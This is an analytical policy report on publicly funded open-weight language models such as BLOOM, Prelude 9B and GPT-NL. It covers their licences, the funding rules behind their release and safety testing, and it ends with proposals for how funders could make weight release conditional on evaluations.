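The table compares eight models. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, made BLOOM. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre made Apertus, and Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, made Olmo 3. Tilde trained TildeOpen with its prize from the Large AI Grand Challenge. Most of the teams chose Apache 2.0, a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the files, including for profit.

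| Model | Public support | Duty to publish weights | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French supercomputer time worth about €3 million | None known | July 2022 | RAIL, which forbids some uses |
| Apertus | Swiss university funds and the national supercomputer | None known | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| TildeOpen | €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours | Weights or research findings | September 2025 | CC BY |
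| Olmo 3 | $75 million from NSF for a longer programme, plus $77 million from NVIDIA | Open models are the purpose of the award | November 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | Horizon Europe grant | Recommended in the standard contract | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| EU Institutional LLM | The European Commission's own project | None known | July 2026, for EU organisations | Apache 2.0 |
| Prelude 9B | Part of OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project | Weights are a deliverable | December 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
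| GPT-NL | €13.5 million from the Dutch government | None known, and the project must recover running costs | On request only | Free for research, paid for commercial use |

### Teams that published without having to

BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Its members planned an open model from the start and tried to deal with misuse through the licence. Under the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), users may not, for example, spread falsehoods to harm others or use the model to interpret medical results. Anyone who shares an altered version has to pass these restrictions on, though they are unlikely to stop someone who means harm.

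The Swiss institutions behind Apertus published versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They were more careful about copyright than most developers. According to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), they removed pages from older web text if the owners had since opted out of AI training.

The developers of EuroLLM-22B, a model from a Horizon Europe project, released a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, their web data and their code, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The European Open Source AI Index lists the model under Apache 2.0. Unless the project's funding call required them to release the model, they could have published an article and withheld it.

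Tilde could have met the terms of its prize by publishing a paper. Instead, it published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, which the contest didn't require. It is harder to establish what the other winners published with their prizes, because some of them had other public grants too. Unbabel, for instance, also worked on EuroLLM, so a model with its name on it did not necessarily come from the contest.

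In the United States, NSF and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a joint award to Ai2 in August 2025 whose purpose was openness. Ai2 had already published the first OLMo model, with weights, code and training data, in February 2024. NSF was therefore paying a developer to continue what it already did, so the award is not a good example of a funder causing a release. It may still be money well spent, since training costs rise and philanthropic budgets may not keep up.

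### How OpenEuroLLM handled its European licensing clause

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, had a much firmer duty to release its model weights. It won the EU's €25 million call for an open language model, and the Commission had listed weights among the call's deliverables. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the project's total budget at €37.4 million.

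OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* lists the first weights as due on 31 July 2026 and the final ones on 31 January 2028. The consortium announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). That was four months after the first due date, but it was not necessarily a breach. The consortium had already released some reference models with 2 billion parameters, which may have counted as the deliverable, and the Commission may have agreed to a new date.

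In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the coordinator, Jan Hajič, wrote that the project still had to secure more computing time for its final models. Without enough computing time, a team can't train the models whose weights a funder requires it to publish.

OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, links to the model's weights, copies saved during training, code, training logs and test results. The consortium has also published the data for the main training phase and is still preparing the data for the last one. Researchers can therefore examine what the model had learned at different points in training, which few commercial developers allow.

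The Commission had planned to restrict Prelude to approved European actors, but OpenEuroLLM released it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where anyone in the world can download it. *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) had already named Hugging Face as a likely channel and set no limit on who could use the model.

The call asked for both an open licence and a restricted group of users, which a project could hardly deliver together. OpenEuroLLM delivered the open licence. It is unclear why the European restriction on users was dropped. The Commission may have removed it while negotiating the contract, or decided that a model of this size raised no security concern.

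In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released the EU Institutional LLM, a French open-weight model that it had trained further on the EU's own translations. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reports that the licence is Apache 2.0 but that only legal entities based in the EU can get access. The licence undoes most of that restriction, because it lets anyone who gets the model redistribute it. The restriction would also do little for security, since the original French model has been public since 2023.

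### GPT-NL: from an open model to a licensed one

In November 2023 the Dutch research organisation TNO announced GPT-NL, an "open language model" that it would build with the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the universities' IT cooperative. The Ministry of Economic Affairs pledged €13.5 million, according to TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). The project's founder, Selmar Smit, told a Dutch news channel that "the source data and the algorithm will be completely public", Computer Weekly reported at the time.

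The GPT-NL team has kept part of this promise. It publishes its code and has released a large share of its training data for anyone to reuse. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this collection contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training collection contained, along with much more English text and program code. The team publishes only a description of the newspaper archives and other texts it licensed from their owners.

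The weights are under a "controlled licence", according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. Researchers are to get them free and companies are to pay. Even approved users have had to wait. The first five pilots began in February 2026, and none of the participants came from the open market, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. The Ministry of the Interior paid for three, and TNO and the NFI ran the other two themselves. TNO planned a wider release, including to researchers, for the second half of the year. In November it was still describing a trial with the newspaper publisher DPG Media.

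TNO and its partners have given several reasons for the controlled licence. They would have different remedies, so it helps to take them separately.

#### The publishers' archives

The Dutch association of commercial news publishers let GPT-NL train on decades of its members' articles. *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report from TNO, explains that the publishers worried about what would happen to their texts once they were in a model. The GPT-NL team responded with technical measures to stop users from extracting the articles. Someone who had the weights without a contract could try to undo these measures, so the publishers have an interest in restricting the weights to users who sign one.

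Despite the access restrictions, copies of GPT-NL's weights already exist outside TNO, because the pilot customers run the model on their own servers. For those copies, the publishers' main protection is the contract.

The publishers also have a financial interest in the licence, because there would be no revenue to share if TNO gave the model away. According to Open Future, they received nothing in advance and are to share half of the net licence revenue with the other contributors.

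#### Recovering the costs

Computer Weekly reports that the subsidy's conditions require the project to recover its running costs. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) adds that the team wants licence fees to pay for further development.

The condition makes more sense given that the money came, according to TNO, from a scheme for applied-research facilities. Charging users of a facility such as a wind tunnel is reasonable because each use costs money, whereas copying a weights file costs almost nothing. GPT-NL does have running costs, for support and new versions, but a free download would add very little to them.

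According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, the GPT-NL project also assumes that Dutch competition law would not let it offer a publicly funded model for free, because that would hurt companies that sell models. No court seems to have ruled on this. Teams in Slovenia and Germany plan to give away the publicly funded models they are building, so either Dutch law is unusually strict or the GPT-NL team has been unusually cautious.

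#### Knowing who the users are

TNO says it wants to know who uses the model so it can tell users about changes, for example when someone withdraws data. With open weights, people who ask a developer to remove their details can't count on users to switch to the corrected version.

Withdrawal is difficult even with a list of users. The team first planned to let data owners leave at any time, but found that it could not retrain the model for each of them. Owners who leave can now either have their texts blocked in the model's answers or keep receiving payment until the next version appears.

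Apertus's developers chose a lighter approach that allows an open download. They accept removal requests and advise users to check every six months for a filter that removes the affected personal data from the model's answers. Users can ignore this advice, so it protects people less well than GPT-NL's contracts could.

GPT-NL's wish to know its users is the easiest of its three reasons to satisfy, since a free registration form would be enough. The state could also have paid the publishers a fixed sum, though they might still have wanted protection against extraction. GPT-NL charges companies a fee mainly because of how the project is financed.

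### What critics say about GPT-NL

Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for different copyright rules, has been the most detailed critic. It complained in June 2026 that GPT-NL was "shrouded in mystery", because the public could not try the model and nobody with access had described its performance on the record. This is a fair complaint about a model that taxpayers financed. TNO could have let outside researchers test the model and publish their results without releasing the weights publicly.

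GPT-NL's available test results were poor. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, found some in a technical document TNO published in late 2025. He compared GPT-NL with three other models on four Dutch-language tests. At least two of the three beat it on every test, and it did barely better than random guessing on factual knowledge.

Open Future then added the smaller version of Apertus to the comparison. It also beat GPT-NL on all four tests, although it is smaller than GPT-NL and its developers did not focus on Dutch. Open Future attributes GPT-NL's lower scores to the project's decision to exclude most web text, even where copyright law allows its use. This explanation is plausible, but Open Future acknowledges that Apertus also had far more training data of other kinds, and GPT-NL's scores date from before its final training.

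Van Oort and colleagues explain that they built GPT-NL to work with texts that users supply, not as a store of facts. Its low score for factual knowledge therefore matters less, but it also did badly on summarising, which matters a great deal for such a model. TNO says that GPT-NL summarises better than GPT-3, but GPT-3 dates from 2020.

The controlled licence may have weakened the model. Wikipedia's texts carry a "share-alike" licence, which requires anyone who adapts them to publish the result on the same terms. The team feared that a model trained on Wikipedia might count as an adaptation, and that it would then have to release the weights freely. It therefore left out Wikipedia, which is some of the best Dutch text available. As a partial substitute, it used a script to turn entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, into Dutch sentences and had another language model polish them.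 The result still read worse than human writing. Open Future thinks the team's fear about the licence was almost certainly unfounded.

GPT-NL's supporters point to its respect for privacy, which the Dutch Privacy Awards recognized. The team removed email addresses and telephone numbers from the training data and published a data protection impact assessment of the whole system. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the French privacy regulator adjusted its guidelines in response to the project's experience. Privacy First is not a neutral source, since it runs the awards and based its article on the team's own account. But critics can read the impact assessment themselves, and few AI developers have published one.

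### What the teams tested before release

The teams' safety work varies a good deal, as do the limits they set on access.

| Model | What the team held back, and why | Safety work reported |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Permission for some uses, to discourage misuse | Tests for social bias |
| Apertus | Nothing from the weights | Tests for bias, toxic language and harmful requests |
| TildeOpen | Nothing from the weights | A warning that the model has no safety training |
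| Olmo 3 | Nothing from the weights | Tests of whether the chat versions refuse harmful requests |
| EuroLLM-22B | Nothing from the weights | Mainly tests of ability, such as reasoning and translation |
| EU Institutional LLM | Access from outside the EU, apparently for sovereignty | A test of ability on EU texts |
| Prelude 9B | Data from the last training phase, until it is ready | A warning that the model has no safety training |
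| GPT-NL | Open access to the weights, for the reasons above | A data protection assessment, and removal of harmful texts from the training data |

None of these entries is a test of what a hostile user could do with the model after fine-tuning it, so even a good score for refusing harmful requests is weak evidence of how altered copies would behave.

OpenEuroLLM warned that Prelude has had no safety filtering, does not refuse anything and should not serve as a chatbot without further work. A version with further training was to follow within weeks. The order of release probably made little difference, although releasing the model without safeguards first looks careless. Anyone who wanted a model without refusals could have removed them from the later version.

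A better defence is that these models are weak by current standards. Prelude has about 9 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations, or 5% of the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, reaches 63% of the threshold. Criminals can already download more capable models from commercial developers.

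The Commission made safety validation one of the measures of success in OpenEuroLLM's funding call. The consortium published detailed scores for languages and general knowledge with Prelude, but mentioned no test for misuse in its announcement. OpenEuroLLM has already started on a 32-billion-parameter model. Even a short misuse test on Prelude would have given the team some practice before it has to judge a stronger model.

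### No known case of weights withheld over misuse

No publicly funded project is known to have permanently withheld the weights of a finished model because people might misuse it. This holds for the eight models in the table and for the other language-model projects that Drabczyk and Tarkowski studied, in Poland, Slovenia, Germany and France. The closest case is Sweden's GPT-SW3, whose developers limited access partly because of the risk of misuse and lifted the limit after ten months.

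These are mostly large, well-publicised language models from Europe and the United States. There could easily be an exception among military projects, small scientific models or models from other parts of the world. A team that trains a risky model may also decide not to mention it. Most of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey have no public weights. Some of their developers may have worried about misuse, but they could equally have wanted to sell the models or simply not have uploaded them.

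The grounds for withholding in EU grants remain largely untested for misuse risks. There is no sign that a developer has asked to withhold weights for this reason, so the lack of cases is not good evidence that funders would refuse. The teams also reported little testing for dangers, so the absence of cases does not show that they looked for dangers and found none.

### Did the funding rules cause the releases?

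Drabczyk and Tarkowski start from the view that publicly funded projects have to publish open models, including at least the weights. Their evidence comes from eight interviews, mostly with teams that build open-source models. The interviews are good evidence of how such teams work, but not evidence that the rules made them open, because the researchers chose people who were already committed to openness.

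A national research law requires the Slovenian project GAMS to publish publicly funded technology. Its team also considers publication a moral obligation, and would probably continue publishing without the law.

Some publicly funded projects have released model weights without a mandate. BigScience, the Swiss institutions and the EuroLLM team all published theirs even though, as far as anyone can tell, their funders did not require it. Tilde also published its weights when a paper would have been enough.

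OpenEuroLLM is the project where an openness mandate most plausibly worked, but its partners, too, already tended to share their work. Several had built and shared large collections of training data in an earlier project. The Commission's scoring also favoured openness, so groups that wanted to withhold their weights had little reason to apply. The call may have mainly selected a team that already favoured openness, and changed its behaviour little.

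#### What the mandates did change

The rules seem to have had more influence on the terms of release. An interviewee told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that the Digital Europe Programme requires results that companies can use commercially. A university team might otherwise have chosen a research-only licence.

This requirement also affected what the teams trained on. EU copyright law has two exceptions that allow developers to analyse texts by computer. One covers scientific research by research organisations, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. The other is open to everyone, but developers have to leave out texts whose owners have objected. The Polish project PLLuM, made up of research institutions, could have used the research exception but chose the stricter general one because companies were to use the model. SOOFI, the German consortium behind Soofi S, began with the research exception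 and later switched for the same reason.

It is unclear whether the law requires this, and OpenEuroLLM still relies on the research exception, though it also excludes texts whose owners have opted out. But the teams acted on their own reading of the law. Checking for opt-outs took staff time and computing power, and excluding texts left the teams with less to train on, which does the most harm in small languages. A funder that requires commercially usable weights may therefore get a somewhat weaker model.

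Funding rules can also make a model less open. GPT-NL's subsidy required the project to recover costs, and its team concluded that they had to charge companies. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a funding rule affecting access to weights.

#### Sovereignty and the wish for users

Sovereignty, a popular explanation for open European models, helps to explain why governments pay for these models but not why only some teams publish the weights. The University of Edinburgh, a partner in EuroLLM, presents the project's "full openness" as a way for Europe to lead in AI. TNO calls GPT-NL sovereign but keeps the weights under licence. The Commission also gave sovereignty as the reason for a model that only organisations in the EU may download.

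The wish to attract users explains more about why projects release their weights. PLLuM's team wanted civil servants and businesses of all sizes to use its models, and Ramírez Sánchez lists downloads among OpenEuroLLM's measures of success. A public project whose model is weaker than commercial ones will struggle to sell it, but people may still try it if it is free and good at their language. GPT-NL has chosen to sell its model instead, and its first customers were its own makers and a ministry.

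Research culture probably matters as well. Academics build their reputations on work that others can use and cite, and a model kept on a private server adds little to those reputations. Tilde and Ai2 are not universities, but they recruit from the same field and publish in the same venues.

A proper test would compare similar teams under calls with and without a duty to publish, including the applicants who lost. Nobody seems to have done this. The existing cases also come from a period when publishing cost these teams little, because few buyers would have paid much for their models. A mandate would make more difference if a publicly funded team trained a model it could sell for a lot of money, as EUROPA's developers hope to do.

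## Does public funding create a claim to the weights?

If EUROPA's model turns out to be worth a lot of money, many Europeans will feel that they have already paid for it. The argument for giving them the weights has three premises:

1. The public paid for the model.
2. What the public pays for should be available to it.
3. A model is available only if its weights are.

Each of the three premises is only partly true. If all three held without exception, every publicly funded developer would owe the public its weights, regardless of the grant agreement's terms.

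### What the public has paid for

The public often pays only part of a model's cost, as it did for Prelude 9B and Olmo 3. A company that paid the rest can fairly ask why the public should get the whole model. The usual answer is that the model would not exist without public funding, which is true of only some projects.

It also matters which public paid. European taxpayers helped finance Prelude, but anyone in the world can download it. Payment alone would justify giving the weights only to Europeans, as the European Commission's translation department tried to do. A worldwide release needs a further reason, for example that extra copies cost taxpayers nothing, or that foreign researchers will find mistakes Europeans missed.

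The second premise conflicts with how governments fund most research. Recipients of EU grants own their results and may sell them. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofits and small companies patent inventions made with federal money and license them exclusively. The government keeps a licence for its own purposes and can, in limited circumstances, make the owner license others, but taxpayers get no right to use the invention for free. The Act covers patentable inventions, so it applies more readily to a new training method than to a file of weights. Still, it shows that American lawmakers did not think public funding ruled out private ownership.

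An arrangement can be legal and still be unfair. Publishers lawfully charged taxpayers to read research that taxpayers had financed, until funders changed the terms. The case for exclusive rights is also stronger for some results than for others. A promising drug molecule needs years of expensive development, which a company may not pay for if rivals can copy the result. People can use a trained model straight away, so this argument for exclusive rights is weaker for weights, though a company may still have to build and support a product around them.

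A better objection to the second premise is that governments fund many things that they have good reason not to hand out. A statistics office holds everyone's census returns, and a public laboratory may store dangerous viruses. The public benefits from both without getting copies. Paying for something gives the public a claim to benefit from it and some say over its use, but not necessarily a claim to possess it.

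Advocates of open weights have stronger arguments for the third premise. A model hosted on a website is enough for someone who wants a translation, but not for a researcher studying the model's internals or a hospital that keeps its patient data on site. Hosted models also don't work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone.

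A host can also cut off access to a model. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, a paper for a research institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris, Baker (2026) points to the US order that interrupted access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026. A European public host would depend less on US government decisions, but it would need money to keep running after the grant ended, whereas downloaded weights keep working.

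A funder could meet many of these needs without publishing the weights. It could pay for several years of hosting, supervised access for researchers, and copies for hospitals under contract. All of this costs more than uploading a file, though, and GPT-NL shows that a project can withhold its weights without giving the public another way to try the model.

The argument from public money therefore supports releasing weights by default. A developer who withholds them owes the public a good reason and as much access as that reason allows.

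### Why a funder should not promise release in advance

The safety argument is mainly about timing. A funder writes its call for proposals before anyone knows what the resulting model can do, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The victims of misuse never agreed to the risk, and may live in countries that had no say in the funding. A funder should therefore not use the call to commit itself or its grant holders to publication.

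The least convincing argument against release is that it puts people at risk without their consent. Governments do the same whenever they license a chemical plant. Withholding a model also hurts people who had no say, such as patients whose hospital could have used it, although a decision to withhold can be reversed later and a release can't.

A simple calculation shows when a safety test is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that the test detects the danger, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *d* the cost of delaying a safe one. If the test never raises a false alarm, waiting is worthwhile when

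p × q × H > (1 − p) × d

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and the test would catch half of all dangers. Waiting for the test makes sense if the harm would be more than 198 times the loss from the delay. If the delay is two months, a model that might help someone start an epidemic easily meets this condition, but one that might make spam slightly more convincing probably doesn't. False alarms would make testing less attractive, because the public would lose the use of some harmless models.

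Nobody can estimate *p* well before a model is trained, which is a reason to make the decision later. But a team that doesn't plan its tests early will have nothing to base that decision on.

### What people can already download

*H* should include only the harm that a release would add, which is small if a stronger model is already public. This is the marginal-risk reply to the safety argument. The comparison should mainly be with other open-weight models, because a closed model's host can block users.

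The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open models' scores on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla gets about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can handle.

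The gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers prepare their models for the public tests.

For most publicly funded language models, there is a strong argument that releasing the weights adds little risk, because more capable models are already available. Prelude and Apertus are well behind the best open-weight models on either kind of test. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that one of those leading models, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Withholding Prelude's weights would not have stopped anyone from using GLM 5.3.

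The reply is weaker for other models that public money might produce.

| Publicly funded model | What people can already download | Strength of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| General language model such as Prelude | Much more capable models | Strong |
| EUROPA, if it trails the best open-weight model | A more capable model overall | Strong, unless EUROPA is unusually good at something dangerous |
| EUROPA, if it matches the best closed model | Models about three months behind, at the current gap | Weak until open rivals catch up |
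| Specialised biology model that leads its field | Nothing as good at the same task | Very weak if the task is dangerous |

The last row is the most worrying because ordinary grants do pay for such models. Raschka's comparison uses a single overall score, so it can't show whether a small model is the best in the world at predicting how a virus mutates. A team that relies on the marginal-risk reply should compare its model with public ones on the specific task that could do harm.

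The reply also depends on what other developers do. Baker cites a July 2026 Reuters report that China was considering limits on foreign access to its best models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the models they had already released would still be available, so the reply would be just as strong for a public model no better than those. But a new and better public model could become the most capable one available to download, and might remain so for more than three months.

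Supporters of release seldom mention that a weaker model also adds little for users if stronger weights are already public. Most of what Prelude adds comes from its documented training and its coverage of European languages rather than its general ability. Those benefits are still a good reason to publish it, since the added danger is close to zero.

### Where advocates and governments stand

Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, makes the fullest case for tying European money to openness. She wants every AI model project that seeks public funding to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires releasing the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data. Projects that went further, for example by publishing the data, would get more money and computing time. Even the minimum would be demanding, since Mozilla looked at 16 notable open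 releases and found that none came with the data information the definition requires.

Baker does not propose an exception for dangerous models. She considers "secret is safer" a recurring mistake, because secrecy lets companies hide their errors and makes regulation harder. Her main evidence is Firefox, whose developers worked in the open, paid people to report bugs, and set a new standard for browser security.

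The comparison with Firefox is limited because a browser's makers can send every user a fix for a flaw, but no fix can remove a capability from a model once it is published. Openness now carries a new risk even for browsers, because the security fixes in the GLM 5.3 experiment were Firefox's own. Baker is right that secrecy would leave the public relying on the developer's claims, but independent testing could solve much of that problem without a public release of the weights.

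Baker also cites a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, which found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions. The citation is accurate but incomplete, because NTIA added in its *Recommendations* that the evidence was also insufficient to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate.

CFG also supports open weights, mainly for European independence, but it opposes a general openness requirement. It points out that governments often need the best available technology, which may be closed, and that smaller firms may rely on intellectual property to make money. It wants openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", with government safety institutes taking the lead on risk thresholds. It also warns that one serious incident could turn the public against open models, much as accidents did with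 nuclear power. People who care more about openness than safety would have the most to lose from that reaction.

One of CFG's other proposals fits badly with this. It suggests that applicants who plan open-source projects could get preference for computing time at the EU's AI Factories. If they had to commit firmly to releasing the weights, they would be doing so before anyone could show that the model was safe. Giving preference to applicants who promise to publish the weights if the model passes its tests would avoid the conflict.

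Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance made this appeal in early December, citing lower costs among the benefits. Such benefits are a reason to keep open models legal, but they do little to settle whether a grant holder should have to publish one.

US policy has favoured open weights under both recent presidents, though the emphasis has changed. Under President Biden, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Possible measures included restricting models to hosted access or sharing the weights only with selected users. Meanwhile, NTIA said, the government could subsidise open models, for example through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives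 researchers computing time and other resources.

President Trump's administration moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. FedScoop (2025) quotes its call for "leading open models founded on American values", which could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the administration also wanted to expand access to computing through NAIRR. The administration left the decision on release to developers. Its main argument was about American influence and innovation, so a taxpayer could not use it to demand the release of a particular model.

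The administration's voluntary safety review of new models at first left out open ones, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early August. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. An American team with a very capable model might therefore not know whether the government would want to test it before the weights went online.

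Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted a release, while CFG wants developers of advanced models to provide evidence of safety before they publish. Both positions can be reasonable. A government ban restricts everyone, whereas a funder only sets terms for people who have asked for its money, so a funder can demand more evidence of safety than a legislature should.

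### Changing the terms of funding

The most direct reform is to make release conditional on an evaluation. The funding call would require the team to publish the weights if the model passed agreed tests, and to offer some other form of access if it failed. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and that it publish the results as far as possible. A funder could reduce costs by first comparing the model with those already available to download. A model that was no better at any dangerous task would need no further tests, which would exempt most of today's public language models from further testing.

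A conditional duty to release weights depends on the quality of the tests. They should include attempts to remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and even then they will miss some dangers. The team that trained the model is a poor judge of it. Academics who want citations may test their model too leniently, and a company that wants to sell its model may prefer that it fail, so that the weights stay private. An outside tester paid by the funder would help with both problems.

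The funder also has to act quickly. NTIA notes that restrictions work best before a new ability in closed models reaches open ones, and calls the time between the two the "policymaking runway". At the current gap, the runway is three or four months, although Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the Commission starts negotiating only when a dangerous ability appears, its 45 days for answering an amendment request could use up as much as half of that time. The test and its consequences therefore need to be in the original contract.

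A second reform is an explicit safety exception. Unlike the existing ground of legitimate interests, it would also cover the extra duties set by funding calls. A new clause could let a developer limit access if documented tests showed that publishing the weights would add a serious danger to the public. The developer would then have to offer the widest access that was still safe and reconsider the decision every year.

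Companies might use the exception to protect their products. The condition about substitute access makes this less attractive, because they would still have to let vetted researchers, including those at rival firms, study the model. The yearly review would prevent them from relying on a danger that was no longer marginal. The exception would also help honest developers, who now have to present a threat to the public as a threat to themselves.

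Changing the payment rules would make both reforms more effective. A grant holder that loses money by not publishing has a financial reason to play down a bad test result. The funder should pay in full for a properly documented decision to publish or withhold the weights. To avoid paying for secrecy, it could hold back the final instalment until the weights are public or the substitute access is working.

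Baker's proposal to give more money to more open projects could bring back the pressure to release weights. A team that expected extra funding for public weights would again lose money if it withheld them out of caution. The funder could instead base the extra funding on publishing the code, test results and data documentation, which are usually safer to release, and neither reward nor penalize a justified refusal to release weights.

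Finally, the funder could run the gated access itself, or pay a public computing centre to do so. This would help when a consortium breaks up at the end of its grant, and it would stop a company from deciding which competitors may see the model. CFG suggests secure environments in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving the file, which would also reduce the risk of leaks. The funder would need the recipients' permission, since they own the weights, and would have to settle in advance who would be liable for misuse.

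A public body might not manage access to the weights well. NIH, for example, has apparently still not replaced its temporary ban on sharing genomic models. A collection of the most dangerous publicly funded models would also attract thieves. Funder-run access therefore makes sense for a few models that are both valuable and risky. It would waste effort on a model like Prelude, and a team that can filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data may not need it either.

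The European Commission could try most of this without new legislation by adding a test, a safety exception and a payment rule to the next call that asks for open weights. A general rule would have to go into the standard grant agreement, and the best opportunity to add it is the research programme that starts in 2028.
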